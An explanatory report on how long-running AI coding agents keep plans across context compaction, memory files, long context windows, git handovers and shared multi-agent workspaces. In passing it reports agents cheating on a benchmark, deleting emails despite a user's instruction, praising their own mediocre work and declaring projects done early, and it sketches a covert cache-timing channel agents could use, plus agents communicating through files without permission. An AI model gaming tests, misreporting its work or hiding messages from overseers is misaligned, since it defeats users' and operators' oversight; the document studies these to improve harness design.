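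This kind of failure does not show up in benchmark scores, because the goal stays fixed and the agent's progress is on disk. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether OpenCode compacted at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex was the exception, scoring 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 and above. Agents that cheated on ProgramBench had started before the first compaction, so the lost rules do not explain the cheating.

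One remedy is to keep constraints out of the text that the model rewrites. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and copy any constraints to a separate list, which the scaffold appended to every summary. The list held more than 90% of the constraints. In a test where the model chose between an action that obeyed the constraint and one that broke it, compliance rose from about 54%, close to chance, to 93–96%. Chen reinserted each rule after every compaction, which added about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero. Compaction also didn't increase violations when the rule was in the system message, which scaffolds usually preserve, but it increased them by 45 points when the rule came from a memory entry. A rule in a memory file is therefore safe only if the scaffold reloads the file after compaction.

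An agent may still disobey an instruction that is copied exactly. When Wang and colleagues repeated the inbox instruction immediately after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

### Training a model to write its own continuation file

Developers can also train models to handle compaction. According to Salle and colleagues, the code editor company Cursor has its Composer model summarise its own work during reinforcement learning, so that training rewards summaries that let the model finish the task.

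Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II*, use ordinary files instead. In their test suite, Coding Agent Memory Gym II, each task has a folder that persists after the context is cleared. As the context approaches its limit, the model must write a continuation file of limited size. The scaffold then clears the context and passes on only the file's path, so the model has to open the file to recover anything.

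The training method, CAMP-II, is a form of distillation, where a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The student attempts a task, and the teacher, whose weights stay fixed, assigns a probability to every token the student wrote. If the student's probability for a token was p and the teacher's is q, the training signal is log q − log p. Training makes the token more likely when q is higher than p, and less likely when it is lower. The signal covers the words in the memory files as well as the actions, so the student gets feedback on each note without waiting for the task to succeed or fail.

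Luo and colleagues gave rival memory systems the same teacher and 4-billion-parameter student, Qwen3.5-4B. The best rival, MemOPD, rewrites a compact memory at every step. CAMP-I, the team's earlier method, uses the same files but learns only from success on the task. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Environment | Untrained | MemOPD | CAMP-I | CAMP-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop: a series of purchases that depend on each other | 77.3 | 93.0 | 85.2 | 100.0 |
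| Coding: software repairs | 27.3 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 37.5 |
| AutoResearch: developing machine-learning models | 46.1 | 39.1 | 38.3 | 64.1 |
| General: business documents and systems | 39.8 | 62.5 | 68.8 | 81.2 |
| Visual: building websites | 36.0 | 37.3 | 46.5 | 40.2 |
| Average | 45.3 | 51.8 | 54.2 | 64.6 |

MemOPD needed a preliminary round of training on examples. Without it, the student never submitted a correct answer in any environment. The other competing methods averaged between 36.6% and 49.8%, and two of them did worse than the untrained student. The 27-billion-parameter teacher averaged 76.0%.

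Further tests suggest that the gain comes from what the model learns to write. When the researchers removed the training signal from the memory text alone, most of the gain disappeared. Removing it from the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered the average only from 64.6% to 63.3%. In another test, which changed the memory files at the first change of context, agents that kept their own files did best, agents given files from another episode did worse, and agents with no files did worst.

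Replacing the files with special memory tools or a summarising procedure lowered performance by 16 to 17 points. Luo and colleagues attribute this to familiarity, since both models' original training included a great deal of ordinary file use. Before the new training, memory operations made up 21.6% of the student's actions when it used files but only 5.9% when it used summarising, so files gave the teacher more examples to correct.

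The trained model's score also rose on two outside benchmarks, from 23.1% to 30.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 11.2% to 18.1% on SWE-Bench Pro V2. But the same team designed both the method and the main test, and trained only small models. The scores measure whether tasks were finished, not whether the shortened history kept a user's prohibitions.

A continuation file can lose a commitment just as a summary can, because the model rewrites its state into the file at each change of context. Notes that the agent leaves unchanged elsewhere in the folder avoid this loss, provided the agent opens them.

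### Compacted state that users cannot read

Codex receives compacted history as an encrypted block, so nobody outside OpenAI can check whether a rule is still in it, as they could with an ordinary summary. OpenAI returns the same kind of item to other developers who use its interface, and its current guide calls the item "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Developers can set a threshold for automatic compaction, request compaction when they choose, or send the whole history to a separate service that returns a compacted version. With automatic compaction, the client can then drop everything before the latest encrypted item.

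The contents of the encrypted item depend on the route. If a developer adds a tool mid-conversation, automatic compaction preserves the tool's definition in the item, but the other two routes do not. Developers can learn this only from the guide or from a failure, because they can't inspect the item.

OpenAI has also changed its description of compaction. A post in its developer forum, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, quotes earlier documentation for the separate service, which said that all the user's messages were kept word for word and only the rest was encrypted. Under that rule, an instruction such as "don't delete anything until I confirm" would always have survived. The current guide says only that the compacted version can include items from the earlier context. A customer can check whether the instruction is among them. If it isn't, the customer can't tell whether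 the encrypted item preserves it, so the safe course is to send the instruction again.

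## Context windows above a million tokens

A longer context window lets an agent work longer before compaction. As long as the whole history fits, the scaffold drops nothing, and the user's first instruction stays in the context word for word. In late 2026, most leading models accept about a million tokens, and very few accept more.

### Which models accept a million tokens

| Model | Context window (tokens) | Longest standard reply | Price per million tokens, input / output | Surcharge for long prompts |
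|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | $8 / $40 | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | $4 / $20 | None |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | $2 / $10 | None |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | $0.10 / $0.50 | Five times the price above 100,000 tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | $10 / $50 | Above 272,000 tokens, double for input and 1.5 times for output |
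| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,000,000 | 64,000 | $3 / $15 | None listed |
| Grok 4.6 | 500,000 | Not listed | $2 / $6 | Double from 200,000 tokens |

The Claude windows and base prices come from Anthropic's *Models overview*. The figure for Haiku's surcharge comes from AI Toolbox, which sells browser extensions for chatbots. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens for the model, which leaves room in the window for the longest reply. OpenAI applies its surcharge to the full request, so a prompt of 272,000 tokens costs $2.72 and one of 273,000 costs $5.46.

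Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* gives the context window and price of the company's newest model. Neon's 64,000-token output limit applies only to immediate responses. NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window*, citing Google's technical description, reports that Neon can write up to a million tokens with "background decoding".

xAI is the exception. Its page *grok-4.6* lists a window of 500,000 tokens, and its newest model, Grok 4.7, has the same limit. The older Grok 4.3 and 4.20 accept a million. The earlier Grok 4.1 Fast accepted two million, according to Sim's *xAI models*, but AI Toolbox reports that xAI retired it in May 2026.

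The same model can have a smaller context window in a consumer app than it has for developers. Claude Opus 4.6 accepts a million tokens from developers but only 500,000 in paid chats, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. AI Toolbox reports that the Gemini app offers 32,000 tokens without a paid plan.

### How much work fits

The amount of text that fits in a million tokens depends on how the model splits text into tokens. Google estimates that 100 tokens equal 60 to 80 English words. Claude models since Opus 4.7 split text into smaller pieces, and AI Toolbox cites Anthropic's figure of 555,000 words, or 2.5 million characters, per million tokens.

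| Measure | Assumptions | What a million tokens holds |
|---|---|---|
| English words | The ratios above | 555,000 to 800,000 |
| Pages | 300 words per page | 1,850 to 2,670 |
| Lines of code | 40 characters per line, 2.5 to 4 characters per token | 62,500 to 100,000 |
| Agent steps | 5,000 tokens to start, 1,000 more per step | 995 |
| Hours of agent work | The same, at 30 seconds per step | 8.3 |

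The last two rows are the least certain because they assume a size and duration for each step, and agents differ widely in both. If an agent adds 5,000 tokens per step because it reads large files and long test logs, the window fills after 199 steps, or about 100 minutes. Under the more generous assumption, the window holds roughly one working day, so a project of a thousand working days would fill about a thousand windows.

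### Why long contexts are expensive

For every token in the context, each layer of a standard language model computes a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. When the model writes a new token, it uses a process called attention to compare a third list, the query, with the keys of all earlier tokens. It then combines the corresponding values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. Because the old keys and values don't change when new text arrives, servers keep them in memory instead of recomputing them.

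The memory this takes is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

For each token in its context, a model stores keys and values, which are lists of numbers. Each layer has several parallel sets of them, called heads, and the head dimension is the length of each list. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per number, it needs 327,680 bytes per token, so a million tokens would take about 328 GB. That is more than twice the memory needed for the model's weights, which take about 140 GB at the same precision. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 GB, so the context alone would need five of them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't publish these dimensions for their current models, which could use much less memory per token.

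The computation grows faster than the memory. Each token attends to all the tokens before it, so a million tokens require about 500 billion comparisons per head in each layer, a hundred times as many as 100,000 tokens require.

Designers have several ways to shrink the stored data, with different effects on the example model:

| Design | Memory for a million tokens |
|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for each of 64 query heads | 2,621 GB |
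| 8 key-value heads shared among the 64 | 328 GB |
| The same, with 1 byte per number | 164 GB |
| One compressed list of 576 numbers per layer, the size DeepSeek-V3 uses | 92 GB |
| 8 shared heads, but 60 of the 80 layers keep only the last 4,096 tokens | 83 GB |

In the last design, old text can influence the reply only through the 20 layers that still keep it. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp (2025) instead uses sparse attention. It scores the earlier tokens with a method that takes little compute, then applies full attention only to the 2,048 that score highest. This saves most of the computation but little memory, because the model must keep every token in case it is needed later. It can also fail in a new way. If the selection misses the sentence in which the user ruled something out, that sentence has almost no effect on the next token, even though it is in the context.

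### What caching saves

Codex relies on caching, which reuses computation when requests begin with the same text. To make this possible, the server keeps a request's keys and values after the request ends. Anthropic's *Context windows* points out that cached text still takes up space in the context window.

Cached input is much cheaper than ordinary input. Per million tokens, OpenAI charges $1 instead of $10 for Astra, and Google charges $0.15 instead of $3 for Neon. Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 instead of $8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Storing text in the cache costs extra, though. For the previous version, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists $12.50 per million tokens for a cache that lasts five minutes and $20 for one that lasts an hour, compared with $10 for ordinary input. Each later use costs $0.25 per million tokens, so the five-minute cache saves money from the second use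 and the one-hour cache from the third.

For an agent, caching matters more than the base price, because each step resends the whole history. If the agent from the earlier example takes 900 steps without compaction, its calls send 409 million tokens in total. If the scaffold summarises at 150,000 tokens, they send 70 million. At Fable 5.2's prices, the input costs:

| | Without caching | With caching |
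|---|---|---|
| No compaction | $3,272 | $91 |
| Compaction at 150,000 tokens | $558 | $23 |

This assumes that storing text in the cache costs 25% more than ordinary input, as with Fable 5.1's five-minute cache, and that the agent never pauses for more than five minutes. If an agent with 900,000 tokens in its context waits longer than that for a user's approval, the next call costs about $9 instead of $0.18. Caching therefore makes a long uncompacted session affordable, provided the agent avoids such pauses.

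The comparison also assumes that both versions need 900 steps, which favours compaction, because an agent that loses a file's contents may have to read it again. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* raised the window from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens and found that the agent used fewer tokens overall. Anthropic chose the quotation for a product announcement, so it is weak evidence, but the effect is plausible.

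Caching is an expensive way to store a plan for long. In August 2026 Google charged $4.50 per million tokens per hour to store cached context for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At that rate, caching a full million-token window for 30 days would cost $3,240, whereas saving the same text to disk costs almost nothing.

### Accepting a long input and using it

A model that accepts a million tokens may still overlook most of them. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as the context window fills, an effect it calls "context rot".

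The first popular tests of long context windows hid one out-of-place sentence in a long text and asked the model to retrieve it. Google reported in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro did this more than 99% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens. But the question usually shared words with the hidden sentence, so the model needed little more than word matching. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) avoided this overlap. For example, the text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would ask which character has been to Dresden. With 32,000 tokens of text, 11 of the 13 models tested scored less than half of what they scored on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, still fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. All those models are now old, but their results showed that high scores on the earlier tests were weak evidence that a model could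 find information in a long text without matching words.

Two harder tests became common in 2025. In MRCR, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as "write a poem about tapirs", and the model must reproduce the answer to a particular one, such as the third. In GraphWalks, the input is a long list of links between points with meaningless names, and the model must follow the links outward from one point and name all the points at a given distance. The model can't do this with a single search, because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

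| Model | Test | Length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | MRCR, two similar requests | 128,000 | 57.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | MRCR, two similar requests | 1 million | 46.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | GraphWalks | Under 128,000 | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | GraphWalks | Over 128,000 | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | MRCR version 2, eight similar requests | 1 million | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | MRCR version 2, eight similar requests | 1 million | 76% |
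| Gemini 4 Neon (November 2026) | GraphWalks | 256,000 to 1 million | 95.2% |

OpenAI published the GPT-4.1 scores in *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*, and Anthropic published the Claude scores in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.6*. NDTV Profit reports the score for Neon from Google. The two GraphWalks results may use different questions or scoring, but such differences would not easily explain a rise from 19% to 95%. By late 2026 the best models can evidently combine facts across a very long input, at least when the input is tidy and the question is precise.

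Even so, small error rates add up. If a model finds any one fact 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it finds every fact in a set of 20 only 82% of the time. Neon's score is also an average over inputs of very different lengths, so it doesn't show how far performance falls near the limit.

An agent's history is harder to use than a list of links. It may contain ten versions of the same file, of which only the last is correct. These versions resemble the similar requests in MRCR, but the agent isn't given the number of the version to find and has to realise that it needs the latest one.

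The closest evidence from agent work is the compaction study by Salle and colleagues, in which a higher compaction threshold clearly helped only one of three models. The study only covers contexts well below a million tokens, and it does not rule out a large benefit in tasks where something the user prohibited early on still matters.

### One session that lasts longer

Within a single session, an uncompacted context preserves every part of a plan, including the reasoning that other stores usually discard. Anthropic's servers remove earlier reasoning from the history on older models but keep it by default on Fable 5, Opus 4.5 and later Opus models. With those newer models, an agent's reason for rejecting an approach at step 50 is still in the context at step 800.

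Raising the compaction threshold from 150,000 to 900,000 tokens moves the first compaction in the example from step 145 to step 895. This preserves instructions for longer but could make the eventual loss worse. A 5,000-token summary is 1/30 the length of a 150,000-token context, but only 1/180 the length of a 900,000-token one. A scaffold should probably allow a longer summary, or it can save notes to files before the window fills.

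The developers don't treat a million tokens as enough. Anthropic recommends compaction as the main strategy for long-running work, and Google advertises that Neon "handles context compaction reliably in long sessions".

When a session ends, the next one can load its saved transcript. A longer window makes this practical for more work, but the plan still passes between sessions through the saved file, and the transcripts soon add up. If every session adds 200,000 tokens and each new session loads everything before it, the fifth fills a million-token window. Loading the full transcript also isn't always best. In the dashboard experiment by Pedada and colleagues, agents did better with a small bundle, although the samples were tiny.

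Longer windows help even less when many instances work at once. If n instances share a job, and each must read everything that all of them write in a window of W tokens, each can write at most W/n tokens before the windows fill. With a million-token window, that is 100,000 tokens each for ten instances but only 1,000 each for a thousand, or about one step of the example agent's work. A large group therefore has to choose what to share, however long its members' windows are. Something outside the instances must also deliver that text for them to learn from one another.

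A shared cache speeds up reading but generally doesn't pass new information between instances, because an instance benefits from cached text only if it sends the same text itself. There is a small exception, since Anthropic reports with each response how many input tokens came from the cache. A program that sends a chosen text can therefore tell whether another program with access to the same cache sent it recently. In principle, two agents that could both make such requests could use this to signal a single yes or no. The channel would be slow and expensive, but an operator who reads only messages and files would miss it.

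### Copied contexts

Copying a context passes the plan in it to another instance. For example, an agent might read 400,000 tokens of code and agree on a plan with the user before the scaffold forks the session into ten copies that each fix one bug. Every copy starts with the whole discussion, including the reasons and prohibitions that a short handover note might omit.

At Fable 5.2's prices, caching cuts the cost of loading the shared history from $3.20 to $0.08 per copy. The server can also keep one set of stored keys and values for all ten copies, which in the example model takes 131 GB instead of 1,310 GB.

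The copies share only the context from before the fork. If the third copy changes a function so that it returns a price in cents instead of dollars, the seventh may write new code that still expects dollars, because its context still shows the old function. The copies also inherit the original agent's mistakes. If it misread the plan, all ten start with that misreading, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right.

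Merging the contexts is harder than copying them. If ten copies each add 100,000 tokens to a shared history of 400,000, the combined 1.4 million tokens no longer fit in the window. The copies need to exchange something much shorter than their full histories, and in programming work they usually do this through the code.

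## Handing a repository from one session to the next

A coding session mostly leaves behind code, which programmers keep in a repository, a folder that also stores the history of its changes. A new session can open the files to see what exists, read the history to see how the code got there, and bring back an earlier version if recent work turns out to be faulty. It can also run the project's tests, short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. The new session can therefore check the work itself instead of relying only on a description of it in a summary or notes file.

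### How git stores a history

Most repositories use a program called git, which records changes only when a developer or an agent "commits" them. Each commit stores a snapshot of the project's files with the author, the date, a short message and a link to the previous commit. These links lead back to the first version.

Suppose an agent changes a function so that it returns a price in cents instead of dollars, and commits the change with the message "Return price in cents". The command `git log` lists that message above those of earlier commits, and `git diff` shows which lines differ between two versions. `git revert` makes a new commit that undoes an old one, so the original change and its reversal both stay in the history. `git push` copies the commits to a server, where they remain available if the agent's machine is lost.

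Git doesn't check whether a commit message is true or complete, and it doesn't record what happens between commits. If an agent tries three ways of storing prices and commits only the third, the history won't show the other two. How much a successor can learn depends on when the agent commits and what it writes. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, advises telling the agent to run the tests before each commit, and to commit and push after every meaningful unit of work. If a session then loses its computer, it loses only the work since its last push.

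### Anthropic's design of November 2025

A repository alone was not enough for Anthropic's agents to carry a project reliably from one session to the next. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes what went wrong when Claude worked on a request such as "build a clone of claude.ai" across several context windows. The agent tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context in the middle of a feature. In the next session, it found half-written, undocumented code, guessed at what had happened, and spent much of its time getting the basic application to work again. Compaction didn't solve this because it did not always pass on clear instructions. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that many features existed and declare the job done.

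Anthropic's solution was to give the first session a different job from the others. This session, the initialiser, writes a setup script (`init.sh`) that can start the application, a progress file where each session logs its work, and a list of features. It then makes the first commit. For the copy of claude.ai, the list had more than 200 entries. One entry is "New chat button creates a fresh conversation", followed by five test steps, the last of which is to check that the conversation appears in the sidebar. Every entry also has a `passes` field, which starts as false.

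In each later session, the agent reads the progress file, the recent git history and the feature list, then chooses the most important unfinished feature. Before building it, the agent starts the application, tests basic functions, such as sending a message and getting a reply, and repairs anything that is broken. It then builds that one feature, tests it, sets `passes` to true, commits the code with a descriptive message and updates the progress file. The initialiser and the later sessions have the same system prompt and tools, and differ only in their opening prompt.

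| Failure | Countermeasure |
|---|---|
| A session attempts everything at once | The feature list, and an instruction to build one feature at a time |
| A session declares the project finished too early | The entries that still have `passes` set to false |
| A session inherits broken or undocumented work | A commit and a progress note at the end of each session, and a basic test at the start of the next |
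| A session marks a feature complete without testing it properly | An instruction to test the feature as a user would before changing the field |
| A session wastes time working out how to run the application | The setup script |

Unless explicitly told to test as a user would, Claude often tested pieces of the code and missed that the feature as a whole didn't work. Anthropic reports much better results after giving it a tool that operates a web browser. But the tool could not show Claude the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

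The prompt includes an instruction for later sessions to change only the `passes` field in the feature list, and a strong warning against deleting or editing tests. Anthropic chose JSON, a strict data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite it inappropriately than ordinary formatted text. Since no session rewrites the list, requirements aren't gradually lost the way they are in repeated summaries. But the rule also preserves the initialiser's mistakes. The initialiser wrote 200 requirements, possibly from a single sentence by the user. If it misunderstood one, every later session works from the wrong requirement and is instructed not to correct it.

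Osmani estimates in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working version of this method in an evening with a short script and a JSON file. Running it takes longer. The software package *autonomous coding*, which also divides work between an initialiser and later sessions, lists 5 to 15 minutes for each later session. At one feature per session, 200 features would take about 17 to 50 hours.

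Anthropic published no success rates for this design and no comparison with a simpler one. Its post is good evidence that these failures occur, but it does not show how much each countermeasure helps.

### One feature in two sessions

Suppose the agent works on the "New chat" button in session 12. It first writes code that saves a new conversation as soon as the user clicks. All five test steps pass, but each extra click adds an empty conversation to the sidebar. The agent changes the code to save a conversation only when the user sends the first message. This stops the empty entries, but the last test step now fails because a new conversation doesn't appear in the sidebar until the user sends a message. With its context nearly full, the agent leaves `passes` at false and commits the code with the message "Save conversation on first message". In the progress file it writes "New chat button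 works, sidebar entry still missing".

Session 13 reads the history, the note and the feature's entry, then starts the application and repeats the test. It now knows the goal, the state of the work and which step fails, but it has to infer why the code waits for the first message. It makes the obvious guess, that session 12 put the save in the wrong place, and moves it back to the click. All five steps pass, so it sets the field to true, and the empty conversations return. Later sessions have little reason to look at the feature again, because its entry is marked as passing and no test covers the problem.

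If session 12 had added the sentence "Saving on click fills the sidebar with empty conversations" to the progress file, session 13 would probably have chosen another solution, such as a temporary sidebar entry that the application doesn't save. An automated test for empty conversations would have caught the mistake even if session 13 had ignored the note. Committing session 12's first version as well would have helped less, because session 13 could then have seen that the save moved from the click to the first message, but not why.

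### Separate agents for planning, building and checking

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Anthropic, March 2026) describes a system that divides the work among three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. A generator writes the code. An evaluator uses the finished application in a browser, reports bugs and grades the result. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the generator has to try again.

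Anthropic separated the generator from the evaluator because agents that graded their own work praised it even when it was plainly mediocre. The separate evaluator was also too lenient at first. It found real problems and then approved the work anyway, so the developer spent several rounds reading its logs and revising its prompt. This was still much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

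The planner was told to leave the technical details open, since an error in the specification would carry over into everything the generator built from it. The generator and the evaluator settled the details later, one feature at a time, by writing files for each other to read. Before writing any code, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until they agreed. For a program for making video games, the agreement for one stage had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. Such an agreement is a better handover than a line in a feature list, because it defines "finished" precisely enough for another agent to check.

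For the video-game program, Anthropic also gave the same request to a single agent. That agent's version looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The three agents planned 16 features, and their version produced a game that the developer could play, but it cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent's. This is one comparison judged by the system's own developer, so it supports the broad claim that checking helps but not any estimate of how much.

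The need for handovers also changed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it approached what it treated as its context limit, even with compaction, so Anthropic cleared the model's context completely and started a new session from a handover file. Opus 4.5 largely lacked this tendency, so Anthropic ran the whole build as one continuous session with compaction. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the build into single features and had the evaluator check the work only after the generator had finished.

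In a test of this simpler version, the generator worked coherently for over two hours on a music-production program. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found that the record button captured no sound and that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* treats clearing contexts as one example of how a scaffold's assumptions about a model's weaknesses go out of date.

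Better models may therefore need fewer handovers, but large projects will still need many. According to Mishra-Sharma, Claude built a C compiler over roughly 2,000 sessions.

### Success rates over successive changes

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a repository serves as an agent's memory. It has 36 programming problems that grow in stages, with 196 stages in all. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files, then extends it to other languages and more complex searches. Each stage starts in a fresh environment with the agent's own earlier code and a new specification, but without the earlier conversation. The agents never see the tests. None of the 15 models completed every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5 had the highest rate of fully correct stages.

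| Tests that GPT-5.5's code had to pass | Share of stages | Number of stages |
|---|---|---|
| The main tests for the new stage | 66.8% | 131 |
| All tests for the new stage | 28.1% | 55 |
| Those, and all tests from earlier stages | 14.8% | 29 |

In 26 of the 55 stages where everything new worked, something from an earlier stage failed. The agent may have broken it, or it may never have worked. Either way, the next session started with faulty code.

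Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, used real projects instead. They reconstructed 98 steps in the development of seven open-source programs and had agents carry them out in dependency order. Their score combines how completely agents build new features with how well they avoid breaking old ones. Models that scored over 80% on isolated tasks scored at most 38.03% when they had to build on their own earlier work. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, while Gemini 3 Pro fully completed the largest share of steps, at 13.37%.

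A fall like that can come from larger tasks rather than inherited errors. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) had agents make all the changes between two releases of a program as a single task, starting from the human developers' code rather than their own. GPT-5.2 solved 22.92% of these tasks, compared with 72.80% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of smaller repairs.

Deng and colleagues have more direct evidence of inherited errors. As a project went on, their agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but their score for avoiding damage to existing ones stopped improving. Early bugs spread to later features that depended on the faulty code, and agents introduced errors faster than they fixed them, until development stalled.

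Even rare damage can add up over many sessions. Suppose each session adds one working feature but breaks each existing one with probability b, and nobody repairs anything. After n sessions, the expected number of working features is (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ)/b, which never exceeds 1/b. If b is 1%, 200 sessions leave about 87 working features, and the limit is 100. If b is 0.1%, 200 sessions leave about 181. Anthropic's rule of testing the application before building anything new lets agents find and repair broken features, as long as the tests cover them. Deng and colleagues also found that agents did better over long sequences when they explored the code first and tested their changes consistently.

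### Declining code quality

Code can pass its tests and still become harder to extend. Orlanski and colleagues measured this with what they call structural erosion. Each function's weight is its complexity (the number of separate paths through it) times the square root of its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 16, and four functions of 25 lines, each with a complexity of 4. The large function weighs 160 and the small ones 20 each, so erosion is 160/240, or 67%.

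The researchers also measured verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded, and compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python repositories.

| | Agents' code | Open-source repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding options to a program's main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. Each addition was a small change to code that already worked, so a session that only had to finish its own stage had little reason to reorganise the function. The average cost of a stage more than doubled from the start of a problem to the end.

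The comparison with human code is weaker than it looks in the table, because the agents were writing new programs and adding a feature at every stage, while many of the human repositories were established projects that changed more gradually. The rise within the agents' histories is better evidence of decline, because it doesn't depend on that comparison.

Instructions to avoid common kinds of bad code usually made the code cleaner at the start, but it then deteriorated at about the same rate as without them. GPT-5.4's code, however, improved between the first stage and the last. With the instructions, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but its share of fully correct stages also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

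These results do not show how well Anthropic's method would have done, because the basic prompt in *SlopCodeBench* asked agents only to solve the problem and track their code's dependencies, not to keep a progress file. GPT-5.5 had the lowest erosion and verbosity of the models tested with that prompt, so later models' code may degrade more slowly.

### Why results survive better than reasons

If an agent leaves out a necessary function, a test will probably fail. But the tests will still pass if it doesn't record why it rejected another design, because code runs without the reasons behind it. Failed attempts are even easier to lose, because an agent that cleans up its work deletes them before it commits.

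Mishra-Sharma had Claude Opus 4.6 spend several days writing a program that predicts properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. He recommends listing failed approaches in the progress file, with the reasons they failed. In his example entry, the agent switched to a numerical method called Kvaerno5 because another, Tsit5, could not handle the equations. The finished code would contain only Kvaerno5, so a later agent without the note might think Tsit5 a promising way to speed up the program.

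A test can preserve part of a reason where a later session can't easily overlook it, but only for the cases the test covers. Claude could check its results against an established program, CLASS, but for a while it compared them at only one set of physical values, which left it much less able to catch bugs. A later session that saw those tests pass could easily have concluded that Claude's program was correct in general.

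If an agent commits a faulty change and a progress note about it together, reverting that commit removes both from the current files. The note is still in the history, but a new session that reads only the latest progress file won't see it and may repeat the mistake. The agent should therefore record the failure in a new commit after the revert.

Git can't undo anything that happened outside the repository. If a faulty program emails 500 customers and an agent then reverts both the code and the log of sent messages, the next session will find no record of the emails and may send them again. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent's record of its commitments has to include effects on the outside world, such as a partly completed purchase. They reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting state and found that researchers have paid more attention to accumulating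 and retrieving that state than to recovering from errors in it.

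## Several agents at work in one shared workspace

A repository lets one session continue another's work. Many agents can also use it at the same time, but they need a way to decide who does what. The design of their workspace (the files, task lists and message queues they can all use) determines how an agent gets a task, how its results reach the others, and what the team loses if that agent stops.

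### How teams are organised

The simplest team has an orchestrator, an agent that hands out the work. In Claude Code, the main agent can start a subagent with its own instructions and context window, and the subagent returns a report when it finishes. Several subagents can run at once. The orchestrator sees only the reports, which saves space in its context but hides any failed attempt that a subagent doesn't mention. Codex works similarly. Barbaste and colleagues compared eleven coding agents, ranging from Aider, which deliberately has no subagents, to Claude Code, which can nest them.

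Claude Code also has an experimental feature called Agent Teams, which *Agent Team Work Zone* (Wang, 2026) describes in detail. A lead agent assigns tasks from a shared list and combines the results. Teammates can also message each other directly, so an agent that changes a function can warn the agent whose code calls it.

A team can also work without a leader or direct messages. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes 16 Claude instances that wrote a compiler. Each agent worked on its own copy of a git repository and learned about the others only from what they had pushed to the shared copy. Any file that one agent writes and another reads can carry a message, and in 2026 OpenAI's agents communicated through files in a way their developers had not permitted.

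| | Orchestrator and subagents | Team with a task list and mailboxes | Peers that share only files |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an agent sees | A subagent sees its assignment; the orchestrator sees the reports | Its own context, the task list and its messages | Whatever the others have pushed |
| How it gets a task | The orchestrator assigns it | The lead assigns it from the list | It claims one with a lock file |
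| Who merges the results | The orchestrator | The lead | Each agent merges its own |
| If a worker stops | The orchestrator can reassign the task | The lead can reassign the task, but the teammate's context is gone | Pushed work survives, and so does the lock |

If an orchestrator or lead stops, the whole team loses its direction. Carlini's team had neither, but it needed another way to keep two agents from working on the same task.

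### Two agents claim one task

Suppose a team of agents keeps its task list in an ordinary file. At 10:00:00 agent A reads the list and sees that "parse if statements" is free. Agent B reads it a second later and sees the same. A writes its name beside the task at 10:00:05, and B replaces A's name with its own at 10:00:06. Both agents now do the work, and the file no longer shows A's claim. Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on timing.

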